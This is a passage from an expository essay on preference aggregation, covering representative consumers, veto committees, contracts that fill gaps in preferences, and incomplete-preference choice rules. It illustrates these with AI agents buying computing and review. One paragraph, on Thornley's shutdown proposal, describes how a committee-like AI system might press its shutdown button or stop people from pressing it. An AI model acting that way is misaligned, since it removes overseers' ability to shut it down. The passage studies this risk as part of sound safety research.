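Two specialists could make the same purchases as the pair that spends 65% on computing. If one agent cares only about computing and has 65 credits, and another cares only about review and has 35, their combined purchases match the pair's at all prices. The representative wants both goods, although each member wants only one. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give this example to show that many different combinations of members can produce Cobb-Douglas behavior in a group.

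An observer can learn much more about the members from some totals. Suppose a group treats computing and review as perfect substitutes, so it spends everything on computing until the price ratio passes a certain point, then everything on review. Before that point no member can be buying review, and after it no member can be buying computing, so all the members must switch at the same point. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that, among homothetic preferences, perfect substitutes can arise only from members who all have that same preference. They prove the same for goods wanted in fixed proportions. An observer who found either pattern in the total purchases of homothetic agents could therefore work out each agent's preferences.

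### The condition behind both theorems

Gorman's and Eisenberg's theorems both follow from a condition that Jerison (1997) describes in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*. The condition involves each agent's average purchases, which are what an average credit of its budget buys, and its extra purchases, which are what one extra credit would buy. If each agent's share of the total budget is fixed, the group's substitution effects equal the sum of the members' substitution effects minus the total budget times the covariance, across agents, between average and extra purchases.

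A representative exists if the matrix of these covariances is symmetric and positive semidefinite (it has no negative directions). Roughly, agents that spend an unusually large share of their budget on a good must also tend to spend an unusually large share of an extra credit on it. Under Gorman's condition, all agents spend an extra credit the same way, so the covariance is zero. With homothetic preferences, each agent divides an extra credit among goods in the same proportions as the rest of its budget, so the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative.

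The two agents at the start of the previous section had the opposite pattern. On Monday, the review-first agent spent nothing on computing but would have spent all of an extra credit on it. The computing-first agent spent half its budget on computing but would have spent none of an extra credit on it.

Household data give some support to the condition, which implies that purchases vary more from person to person when everyone's income rises by the same amount. Jerison cites studies of French, British and American spending data that are consistent with this. The French data are consistent with it even when goods are divided into 60 categories.

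The symmetry requirement is a bigger obstacle. It holds automatically with two goods, but with three or more, small changes in preferences generally break it. Jerison concludes that a typical economy with more than two goods has no representative consumer. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (*Aggregation without the aggravation?*, 2012) looked for representative consumers in a household panel survey and needed a considerable number of them to cover the sample.

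But Jerison also notes that records of a community's total purchases over time rarely violate revealed-preference tests. This may be partly because the tests are easy to pass. If total budgets grow from year to year, the community often could not have afforded a later year's bundle in an earlier year.

### Whether the representative resembles its members

Economists who use a representative agent usually assume more than that one exists. They give it the same kind of utility function as a person, with a single number for its risk aversion, for example. Jackson and Yariv asked when this is legitimate. In their setup, $V(x,a)$ is the utility that an agent with characteristic $a$ gets from $x$. The group has a representative in the same family if some characteristic $\bar a$ satisfies

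$$\sum_i\lambda_i V(x_i,a_i)=V\Bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i x_i,\;\bar a\Bigr)$$

for every way of giving the members amounts $x_i$, where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. They proved that this is possible only if $V(x,a)=c\cdot x+h(a)$. Utility must be linear in what the agent receives, and the characteristic can only add a constant.

The reason is clear with two agents of equal weight. If one hour of computing moves from one agent to the other, the average stays the same, so the right-hand side does not change. One agent's loss must therefore equal the other's gain, however much each had before, which is possible only if an hour is always worth the same.

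If all members share a single outcome instead of receiving separate amounts, utility no longer has to be linear, but the characteristic must still enter separately. Jackson and Yariv's example is a group whose members differ in risk aversion. An agent with parameter $a$ between 0 and 1 gets utility $(x^{1-a}-1)/(1-a)$ from a shared reward $x$. Its relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly it avoids gambles over a given fraction of the reward, is $a$ at every level of $x$. For the weighted sum of the members' utilities, the same measure is

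$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i a_i x^{-a_i}}{\sum_i\lambda_i x^{-a_i}},$$

which changes with $x$ unless all the $a_i$ are equal. With two equally weighted members whose parameters are 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.76 when the reward is 0.01, 0.5 when the reward is 1 and 0.24 when the reward is 100. The group takes bolder gambles as the stakes rise, although neither member does. A similar problem arises when members differ in patience.

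Despite the paper's title, such a group is still a coherent maximizer, because the weighted sum of two utility functions is itself a utility function, though not of the type that describes each member. The theorem is also consistent with the Cobb-Douglas pair, whose representative is Cobb-Douglas too. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev require only that the representative make the same purchases as the group, whereas Jackson and Yariv require the utilities to match for every division of the goods, including divisions that no market would produce.

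Their result matters most for predicting a group's behavior from measurements of its members. A developer could measure each agent's risk aversion and put the team's average into the usual formula. For the two members above, the formula would give 0.5 at all stakes, much too low for small rewards and much too high for large ones.

### How diversity can make a total better behaved

Kirman and Koch's theorem in the previous section shows that making agents more alike does not guarantee consistent total demand, and making them more different sometimes works better. An agent's demand jumps if it switches all its spending from computing to review when the price ratio passes some threshold. But if a thousand such agents have thresholds spread over a wide range, a small price change makes only a few of them switch, so total demand changes gradually. Kirman traces this observation to the nineteenth-century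 economist Augustin Cournot.

Differences in budgets can also help a market act like a single buyer. According to Kirman, Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below, total purchases of a good fall whenever its price rises, and the market has a unique and stable equilibrium. This holds even if some individuals would buy more of a good when its price rises.

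The mechanism is simplest when many agents share one demand function and their budgets spread evenly from 0 to $M$. For each unit of price increase, the income effect cuts the purchases $x$ of an agent with budget $m$ by $x\,\partial x/\partial m$. Since this is half the slope of $x^2$, the average cut is

$$\frac1M\int_0^M x\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial m}\,dm=\frac{x(M)^2}{2M}\ge 0.$$

On average, then, the loss of purchasing power can only reduce purchases of the good. The same is true of a population in which each class has fewer agents than the class below it, because that population is a mixture of such evenly spread groups.

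In the previous section's example, two copies of one model with budgets of 6 and 15 credits had inconsistent total purchases. The inconsistency disappears if an operator instead runs thousands of copies with budgets spread evenly from 0 to 15. The average copy then buys 2.4 hours of computing and 2.55 of review on Monday, and 2.4 and 2.7 on Tuesday. These choices are consistent because Tuesday's average bundle would have cost 7.8 credits on Monday, more than the average budget of 7.5.

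Kirman rejected the shape of Hildenbrand's income distribution as a description of real economies, though Hildenbrand later argued on empirical grounds that the conclusion should hold anyway. For AI agents, an operator decides how to divide the budgets. A typical allocation might give every copy some minimum, and then the argument above would no longer guarantee the result.

Jean-Michel Grandmont obtained a more surprising result using differences in preferences. In his example, when the agents' behavior is sufficiently spread out, the market has a unique and stable equilibrium even if the agents do not maximize anything, as long as they stay within their budgets.

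A crude example shows how this is possible. Suppose 1,000 agents have equal budgets, and each draws a random number every morning that gives it a 65% chance of spending all its credits on computing and a 35% chance of spending them all on review. No agent looks at prices, and each one's purchases change erratically from day to day. Yet the group always spends close to 65% of its credits on computing, like the Cobb-Douglas pair, so anyone who tested only the total purchases would find an almost perfect maximizer. This works only if the draws are independent. If all the agents used the same random number, the total would be as erratic as a single agent's purchases.

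Kirman concludes that Grandmont's procedure, pushed to its limit, produces a single Cobb-Douglas agent whose behavior matches the economy's but who does not represent the individuals in any meaningful way. The same conclusion would apply here.

### A representative that disagrees with every member

Kirman credits Jerison with the first numerical example, from 1984, of a representative who prefers one of two situations when every member prefers the other. The example has two people with fixed shares of total income and preferences similar to Cobb-Douglas.

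The disagreement in that example was tiny. Jerison reported in 1997 that a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have made the representative agree with the two people. He then constructed an example with a much larger disagreement, in which two agents always have equal budgets. One spends about 81% of its credits on computing and the rest on review, and the other always uses three units of computing for each unit of review. Both goods cost 1 credit per unit at first. If the price of computing doubles, each agent needs 75% more credits to be as well off as before. At this stage both agents are homothetic, so their representative also needs 75% more.

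Jerison next changed the agents so that each one sharply cuts its purchases of computing when it becomes worse off than it was at the start. A fully compensated agent never becomes worse off, so each still needs 75% more credits.

The representative's needs have to be calculated from the group's purchases. One can raise the price of computing in small steps and, after each step, add just enough credits to cover the higher cost of the computing the group currently buys. The first agent buys slightly more computing than the average, so its half of the first payment is slightly too small. It falls below its starting level and cuts its computing, which makes the next payment smaller. Soon the second agent falls below its starting level too. From then on, the group buys so little computing that further price increases appear to cost it almost nothing. By the time the price has doubled, the representative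 has needed only 12% more credits.

Suppose an operator doubles the price of computing and raises both budgets by 50%. Both agents prefer the old situation, but the representative prefers the new one. Jerison checked numerically that the group's purchases still fit a single utility function, so a consistency test would not reveal this disagreement.

These agents are unusual because both buy less review as they become richer. Jerison proved that, at least for price changes of ordinary size, large reversals cannot occur if budget shares are fixed and every agent buys more of every good as its budget grows. Reversals are also small whenever the representative is homothetic, as in most models of whole economies. If a Cobb-Douglas representative divides its spending equally between two goods and one price doubles, the compensation it needs is within about 6% of what the members need. Kirman illustrates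 the reversal with a drawing in which the disagreement looks large, but Jerison objects that the representative in the drawing matches the group's purchases only at the two budgets compared.

The group's direct choices also rule out a reversal. Suppose that in situation A the group could have bought its total from situation B and had credits left over. Then at least one member could have bought its own bundle from B and had credits left over, so that member prefers A. The members can all disagree with the representative only when an observer infers the representative's preference indirectly, from a series of choices at intermediate prices.

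### Why Eisenberg's representative never opposes everyone

In Eisenberg's case, reversals are impossible at any size. The planner's argument above gives the representative's utility at prices $p$ and total budget $M$:

$$V(p,M)=\sum_i\beta_i\log v_i(p,\beta_iM),$$

where $v_i$ is the utility that member $i$ reaches with its share of the budget. If every member is better off in situation B than in situation A, every term in the sum is larger in B. All the weights are positive, so the representative prefers B too. The argument needs the same shares in both situations. If the shares change, the two sums have different weights, and there is no longer one representative to make the comparison.

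This protects the members only when they agree. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev describe a group with a total budget of 3 that spends a third of it on the first good at all prices. Prices then change from (1, 64) to (32, 32). To measure the effect, they use the equivalent variation, the change in budget at the old prices that would have affected a consumer as much as the price change does. If all members share the representative's preferences, the group loses the equivalent of 1.5. But the group could also consist of two specialists. One has a budget of 2 and wants only the second good, whose price halves, so it gains the equivalent of 2. The other has a budget of 1 and wants only the first good, so it loses 31/32. Together they gain 33/32. (The paper prints 63/32, which doesn't match its own formula.)

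The purchases are identical in both cases, so no amount of data on total purchases could show whether the price change helps or harms the group by this measure. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that for groups with homothetic members and fixed budgets, the representative's equivalent variation is the most pessimistic estimate compatible with total purchases. The uncertainty is minor for small price changes. If no price changes by more than 10%, the possible values span at most about 0.5% of the total budget.

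### Risk-averse markets made of risk seekers

A representative can also have a different attitude to risk from every one of its members. Blackburn and Ukhov's *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences* shows that an economy made up entirely of risk seekers can be risk averse as a whole.

For example, this can happen in a small betting market with 200 contracts that each pay 1 credit if demand for the agents' services is high tomorrow, and 100 that each pay 1 credit if it is low. Half of the agents are 90% sure of high demand, the other half are 90% sure of low demand, and each half has 50 credits in total to spend. Every agent's utility is the square of its payoff, so it prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average payoff for certain. Each agent therefore spends all its credits on the outcome it considers likely. As a result, the high-demand contracts cost 0.25 credits each and the low-demand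 contracts cost 0.5.

Suppose an outside observer thinks both outcomes are equally likely. A safe investment, one contract of each kind, costs 0.75 and pays 1, a return of 33%. The whole market costs 100 and pays either 200 or 100, an average return of 50%. To this observer, the agents appear to require a large reward for bearing risk. As long as neither contract costs more than three times as much as the other, the agents' total purchases are exactly those of a single risk-averse investor who has logarithmic utility and thinks both outcomes are equally likely. An operator who used this investor to predict how individual agents behave would wrongly expect caution from agents that stake everything on one outcome.

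*Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* makes the more general point that a population in which everyone satisfies one theory of decision-making may collectively behave as if it satisfied a competing theory. A larger sample would not remove the mismatch, because it is a property of the population itself.

### When someone intervenes

The Cobb-Douglas pair shows how an intervention can make a representative's forecasts fail, as the change in margin requirements did for the representative investor. Suppose both goods cost 1 credit per unit, and the agent that prefers computing has 75 of the 100 credits. The pair buys 65 hours of computing. If the operator swaps the two budgets, the representative's forecast stays at 65 hours because total resources are unchanged. The pair actually buys 35.

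Alternatively, the operator could leave the budgets alone and limit each agent to 50 hours of computing. This would cut the group's total from 65 hours to 55, because one agent was buying 60 hours and the other 5. A forecaster who looked only at the total would expect the limit to have no effect, since two agents could together still buy up to 100 hours.

Kirman cites a similar problem from John Geweke, who constructed an example in which a representative-agent model wrongly predicts the effects of production subsidies. Economists often avoid the issue by stating that they ignore distributional effects. But Kirman points out that many policies are meant to affect some people more than others. Many interventions on AI groups, such as restricting one role in a team or replacing one of its models, would also be meant to affect some members more than others.

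If a model that treats a group as one representative individual makes a wrong forecast, it can be hard to tell whether the model is wrong about how individuals behave or about whether the group behaves like an individual. Kirman's example is American consumption, which responds less to changes in income than a single forward-looking consumer's would. Some economists rejected the theory that consumers are forward-looking, and others assumed that the representative consumer interprets income changes in increasingly elaborate ways. Richard Clarida instead modeled many people who all follow the original theory and differ only in age. Their total consumption was about as smooth as in the real data.

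Marco Lippi found that a group can also appear to have a much longer memory than its members. British consumption seemed to depend on incomes from far in the past, as if a single consumer were solving a complicated planning problem. Lippi showed that the same pattern can come from different people who each respond only to current income or to the previous period's income.

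## Whether contracts turn a group into one maximizer

The agents in the last two sections could trade resources only at market prices. A group can also decide jointly, and one simple rule gives every member a veto over any change. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described a committee that uses this rule to choose a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither minds the other's topping. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

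This committee has incomplete preferences, meaning that it neither ranks some pairs of options nor considers them equally good. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) explains that slightly improving one option can distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar. Similarly, the committee will refuse to swap its mushroom pizza for pepperoni and a free drink, as long as the mushroom lover cares more about mushrooms than about the drink.

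No utility function over pizzas describes these choices, because they depend on which pizza the committee already has. Yet nobody can exploit the committee with a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leaves it with less than it started with. Every trade the committee accepts leaves each member at least as well off, so no series of these trades can make any member worse off.

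Conversely, Wentworth pointed out that if preferences over a finite list of options contain no cycles, one can always describe them as those of a committee in which each member ranks every option and the group prefers B to A exactly when all members do. A system that other agents cannot exploit might therefore be a committee rather than a coherent maximizer.

### How hidden wealth affects a market's choices

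Wentworth's main example of such a system is a market. Its members accept a trade with outsiders only if it leaves none of them worse off, which depends on who owns what.

In the previous section's pair, one agent spends 80% of its budget on computing and the other spends 80% on review. Suppose they hold 50 hours of each good between them and have finished trading with each other. If the first agent has three quarters of the wealth, an hour of computing is worth 1.86 hours of review to both of them, so they will accept an outsider's offer to give them an hour of computing for an hour of review. If the second agent has three quarters of the wealth, an hour of computing is worth 0.54 hours of review, and they will refuse the same offer. An observer who sees only the pair's total holdings cannot tell which case applies.

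The division of wealth depends on past prices, even if all agents start equally rich and prices end where they began. Suppose one agent wants only computing and another always keeps half its wealth in each good. Each starts with goods worth 100 credits, and both goods cost 1 credit an hour. The price of computing rises to 4 credits, then falls back to 1. The first agent makes no trades and ends with goods worth 100 credits. The second sells some computing at the high price, buys more after the price falls, and ends with goods worth 156.25 credits. Its tastes now count for more in the pair's choices than they would have if the price had never moved.

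### Gains that vetoes leave behind

Wentworth argued that competition tends to eliminate systems that others can exploit, but doesn't tend to eliminate path dependence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that a group with path-dependent preferences passes up certain gains, and that capable members would find a way to collect them.

In one of his examples, an outsider offers Alice and Bob two trades. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would end up with one more pepper.

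This persuaded Wentworth, at least for groups of highly capable agents. He and David Lorell then argued that members of a veto committee have a reason to sign contracts that fill the gaps in its preferences, even when they can't pay one another.

### The pizza contract

Their example is a committee of two people, David and John, who assign these utilities to five pizzas:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
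|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both rank sausage first and cheese last, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree only about where anchovy ranks. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. But making both swaps would give them pepperoni instead of mushroom, a change they both want.

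The swaps don't have to come one after the other. Suppose that on half the evenings the committee has mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half it has anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half, which gives David an average utility of 2 and John 1.5. If they sign a contract to accept both swaps, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

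Accepting every swap no longer works if the committee starts with mushroom on 80% of evenings and anchovy on 20%. They would then eat anchovy on 80% of evenings and pepperoni on 20%, and John's average would fall from 1.8 to 1.4. The committee can solve this by randomizing. They always accept pepperoni in place of anchovy, but accept anchovy in place of mushroom only a quarter of the time. Mushroom then falls from 80% of evenings to 60%, pepperoni rises from zero to 20%, and anchovy stays at 20% because it replaces mushroom as often as pepperoni replaces it. Each member gains 0.2 on average.

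In general, if the two situations have probabilities $p$ and $q$, the committee accepts the two swaps with probabilities $a$ and $b$ such that

$$p\,a=q\,b.$$

Because anchovy's frequency stays fixed, nobody has to compare David's liking for anchovy with John's dislike of it. The only net change is from mushroom to pepperoni, so both members gain regardless of their exact utilities.

The contract creates a group utility function that is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weight $w$ on David's and $1-w$ on John's. Mushroom then scores $2-w$, anchovy $1+2w$ and pepperoni $3-w$. For any $w$ between one third and two thirds, the ranking from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, which matches a contract to accept both swaps. When $w$ is one third, mushroom and anchovy tie, which matches accepting the swap between them only some of the time. Economists call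 $w$ and $1-w$ Pareto weights, which are the weights on members' utilities in the sum that an efficient group plan maximizes.

A single agent with incomplete preferences might not see the contract as an improvement. On each kind of evening, the contract swaps one pizza for another that the agent cannot rank against the first, so the principle of Statewise Maximality allows the agent to decline. Under Stochastic Dominance, the agent must prefer the contract, because it offers the same chance of anchovy and replaces a chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues for Stochastic Dominance in cases with this structure. But even an agent that accepts this principle has no reason to swap mushroom for anchovy unless it also expects chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. How much of the ranking a contract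 fills in therefore depends on which offers the group expects.

### What can stop the members from signing

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that their argument might fail if members have different beliefs, are short-sighted or cannot agree on terms. For example, if David and John have different beliefs about how often each offer will come, they will also disagree about which contract keeps anchovy's frequency fixed.

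Even with the same beliefs, they need some way to hold each other to the deal. If each decides separately whether to use his veto, their average utilities in the half-and-half case are as follows, with David's first:

| | John gives up his veto | John uses his veto |
|---|---|---|
| David gives up his veto | 2.5, 2 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| David uses his veto | 3, 1 | 2, 1.5 |

Each member gains 0.5 by using his veto, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable contract solves it, and so can repeated dealings if both members care enough about the future. Soares expects very capable agents to cooperate even without enforcement, because each would take into account that the other reasons the same way.

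Short-sightedness matters when the losses come before the gains. Suppose John and David can swap mushroom for anchovy tonight and anchovy for pepperoni tomorrow. John loses 1 tonight and gains 2 tomorrow, so he signs only if he values tomorrow's pizza at least half as much as tonight's. David gains 2 tonight and must give up 1 tomorrow, when he will be tempted to break the contract. An AI agent that exists for a single task and cares only about that task would have no reason to accept John's side of the deal.

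The members may also fail to agree on terms. When the committee starts with mushroom on 80% of evenings, both members benefit if they always swap anchovy for pepperoni and swap mushroom for anchovy between 12.5% and 50% of the time. David wants the highest figure and John the lowest. They can't choose by adding up their utilities, since the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary. Soares concludes that members also need a shared idea of fairness. He mentions the possibility of giving each member a utility halfway between those of its best and worst acceptable deals, which here means swapping 31.25% of the time. But if David insists on at least 45% and John on at most 20%, they keep their vetoes and the gap in the committee's preferences remains.

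### Thornley's objection to the veto rule

Elliott Thornley objected that this argument assumes the group handles gaps in its preferences by keeping what it has unless every member approves a change. An agent with incomplete preferences could follow a different rule, which might let it avoid losses and collect gains without completing its ranking.

Thornley considers an agent that prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and can't rank B against either. The agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then B for A−. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with something worse than it started with. To prevent this, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that swapped A for B would keep B.

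This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, and B is worse than A. The policy then requires it to choose C, which would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would not have turned down A for two worse options.

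In the pizza example, an agent that starts with mushroom and expects both offers can accept anchovy and then either keep it or swap it for pepperoni. It never ends up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, so it passes up no certain gain, even though it still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni.

For a single agent, this is a convincing reply. It works less well for a group of separate agents, because David really is worse off with pepperoni than with anchovy, and he will use his veto if he has one. A group could avoid this by replacing the vetoes with a coin toss that decides whose plan to follow. David would choose anchovy and John would choose pepperoni, so neither plan ends with mushroom. If someone made the pepperoni pizza slightly better, David would still choose anchovy, so the group would have a gap in its preferences rather than a tie. An AI team's designers choose its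 decision rule, and not every rule gives the members a reason to sign Wentworth and Lorell's contract.

### Planning ahead with incomplete preferences

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this kind of reply into theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts sure losses or passes up sure gains. Under the proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may choose any plan that is still open and acceptable to it, unless that plan was strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is invulnerable, even under uncertainty, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. A follow-up paper listed on PhilPeople, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, looks for the most permissive choice rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

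An agent that follows such a rule might still, over many choices, come to behave as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows in advance what choices it may face, because the plan it follows is only one of several it was free to choose. For choices the agent did not foresee, Petersen proves a limit that applies when the options fall into classes, where the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. If no chance events occur, the agent always remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

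With only mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy on the menu, mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy forms another, so the agent always remains free to choose between pepperoni and anchovy. The theorem does not cover the full menu of five because those pizzas cannot be sorted into classes. The agent can rank sausage against both mushroom and anchovy, but it cannot rank mushroom against anchovy.

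Wentworth objected that an agent which picks a plan at the start and sticks to it behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same decision again. One of Petersen's examples has options A and B and slightly better versions of each, A+ and B+, with no ranking between any version of A and any version of B. The agent first picks one of A and B+, then also picks one of A+ and B. In any single run, its choices fit some utility function. But if it picks A over B+ in one run and B over A+ in another, a utility function would need

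$$U(A)\ge U(B^+)>U(B)\ge U(A^+)>U(A),$$

which is impossible, so such an agent is not a coherent maximizer. But once an observer knows which plan it has picked, the observer can predict the rest of the run by treating it as one.

The disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. The proposal would give a system no preference between being shut down earlier or later, so that it won't spend resources to influence the timing. Wentworth described such a system as a committee in which one member cares only about outcomes where someone presses the shutdown button, and the other only about outcomes where nobody does. If these members made a contract like David and John's, the system might press the button itself in some situations and prevent people from pressing it in others. Petersen answered that an invulnerable agent has nothing to gain from such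 a deal and that Thornley's proposal adds further safeguards. However, Petersen had not yet analyzed an agent that satisfies all the requirements together.

### Samuelson's household

Economists proposed something similar to the pizza contract long before this debate. In 1956 Paul Samuelson asked why a family whose members have different tastes should shop like a single consumer. His answer was that a family can keep redistributing income among its members so as to maximize a joint welfare function $W$. If it always does this, its total purchases are those of one consumer who ranks total bundles $x$ by

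$$U(x)=\max\Bigl\{W\bigl(u_1(x_1),\dots,u_n(x_n)\bigr)\;:\;\sum_i x_i=x\Bigr\}.$$

Redistribution can repair the inconsistent total of the review-first and computing-first agents, who each had 6 credits a day. Suppose they instead pool their 12 credits and divide them to maximize the sum of their utilities:

| | Monday, prices (1, 2) | Tuesday, prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the review-first agent | 9 | 3 |
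| Budget of the computing-first agent | 3 | 9 |
| Total hours of (computing, review) | (6, 3) | (3, 6) |
| Cost of the total on the other day | 15 | 15 |

The pair now chooses consistently, because it could not have afforded either day's total on the other day. It also buys more of whichever good is cheaper. Each agent gives up 3 credits on one day and receives 3 on the other, and its utility over the two days rises from 19.5 to 21. As in the pizza example, each agent loses on one day but gains overall.

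Samuelson's condition is hard even for families to meet. In the late 1970s the British government replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly increased fathers' take-home pay, with a benefit paid to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales reported in 1997 that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. If a household always redistributed its income to maximize one fixed welfare function, changing which parent received the money should not have changed how the family spent it.

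### Why the weights must stay fixed

Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that under standard assumptions, including diminishing returns, any market equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities given the available resources. This can make every market seem like a maximizer. Each member's weight in the sum is 1 divided by the value of an extra credit to that member. Members with more money usually have larger weights, because an extra credit is worth less to them.

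The weights, however, come from the equilibrium, so they can change whenever prices or endowments do. When the review-first and computing-first agents don't share their money, their Monday purchases maximize a weighted sum of their utilities in which the computing-first agent's utility counts two to three times as much as the other's. On Tuesday, the review-first agent's utility counts two to three times as much. The pair maximizes a weighted sum each day, but no single utility function explains both days' purchases. In Samuelson's version, the two weights are equal on both days.

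A contract can keep the weights fixed only if the members agree to it before they know who will benefit. On Monday morning, the computing-first agent has no reason to hand over 3 credits unless an earlier agreement binds it or it expects repayment on Tuesday. If the members negotiate again each morning, the member who benefits from that day's prices can refuse to share, and the pair goes back to its inconsistent purchases. An AI team that renegotiates after every task could have the same problem, even if each agreement is efficient.

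### Whether economists had already proved it

Thomas Kwa and Ryan Kidd searched the economics literature for a proof that markets lack a utility function, and Kwa reported that they had found nothing general enough to be meaningful. They looked mainly at two theorems, one by Gorman and one by Jackson and Yariv, and were right that neither answers Wentworth's question. Gorman's theorem concerns groups whose purchases don't depend on how members divide the money. Jackson and Yariv's theorem rules out only a representative of the same type as the members.

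But their conclusion is too strong, because other results rule out a utility function of any form. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem implies that, with two or more goods, some groups of textbook consumers have total demand that no utility function can explain. Jerison's work indicates that a typical economy with more than two goods has no representative consumer, even when each member's share of the total budget is fixed.

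Wentworth's claim is about a group that accepts or refuses trades depending on a hidden division of wealth, and neither result is quite the same. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem describes how total demand responds to prices when endowments stay the same. It does not cover a series of trades that make some members richer.

A veto committee without contracts will not swap x for y or y for x if one member strictly prefers x and another strictly prefers y. Its preferences are therefore complete only if no two members ever strictly disagree. Members who own goods privately and want more of them disagree about every transfer from one to another, so a market's preferences over who owns what are always incomplete. Economists call this the incompleteness of the Pareto ranking, which places one outcome above another only if somebody gains and nobody loses.

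The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem also does not settle whether contracts could remove the inconsistency, because its agents trade only at market prices and never share their budgets. The agents in Debreu's proof could form a household like Samuelson's, redistributing their budgets every day to maximize one fixed welfare function. Their total purchases would then be consistent without any change in their individual preferences.

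## Groups whose members differ in beliefs or patience

The pizza contract works only if David and John agree on how often each offer will come. For groups that agree on all probabilities, Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, worked out what the group's utility function must look like if the group respects unanimous opinion. His theorem needs three assumptions:

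- **Expected utility.** Each member ranks uncertain options by the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. So does the group.
- **Shared beliefs.** Everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of each option.
- **Unanimity.** If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, $U=\sum_i w_iu_i$, plus a constant that doesn't affect choices.

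The unanimity assumption implies that the group's utility for an option can depend only on each member's expected utility for it. If a fair coin decides between two options, each member's expected utility is the average of its utilities for the two, and the same must be true of the group. With a biased coin, the averages are weighted by the coin's probabilities. The group's utility can meet this condition for every coin only if it is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

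The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that a group behaves like a maximizer. It shows that if such a group respects unanimity, only the choice of weights is left open.

### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

Unanimity is much harder to respect when beliefs differ. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, and each is 85% sure that he will win. The duel is worth $0.85-0.15\times5=0.1$ to each, so both prefer to fight.

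Suppose the pair were a single maximizer with weight $w$ on the first man's utility and $1-w$ on the second's. The group's utility would be $6w-5$ if the first man won and $1-6w$ if the second did. If $w$ is from 1/6 to 5/6, neither number is positive, so the group could never strictly prefer the duel, whatever it believed about who would win. It could prefer the duel, as both men do, only if one man's utility counted more than five times as much as the other's.

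Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered groups whose beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and whose values depend only on the members' values. They proved that if such a group also adopts any belief that all its members share, and always makes efficient decisions, then its beliefs must be those of one member.

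Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion for a fixed set of members. If their beliefs are diverse enough that no member's beliefs are a weighted combination of the others', requiring the group to be indifferent whenever all members are leads to some form of dictatorship. Under a stronger unanimity condition and some minimal agreement among members, no solution exists unless all members have the same utilities. The same is true with utilities and beliefs exchanged.

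The reason is visible in the sum that an efficient plan maximizes. Each member evaluates the plan with its own beliefs, so if the plan leads to outcome $x_s$ in state $s$, the sum is

$$\sum_i w_i\sum_s p_i(s)\,u_i(x_s)=\sum_s\sum_i \bigl[w_i\,p_i(s)\bigr]u_i(x_s).$$

In state $s$, member $i$ therefore has an effective weight of $w_i\,p_i(s)$. If all members have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the relative weights are the same in every state. Otherwise, each member has more relative weight in the states it considered more likely than the others did.

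The problem disappears if every $u_i$ is the same function $u$, because the sum is then the objective of a single maximizer with utility $u$ and beliefs $\sum_i w_ip_i(s)$. AI agents that all want the same proof finished can thus disagree about which lemma is hardest and still plan as one agent.

### Whether to respect such agreement

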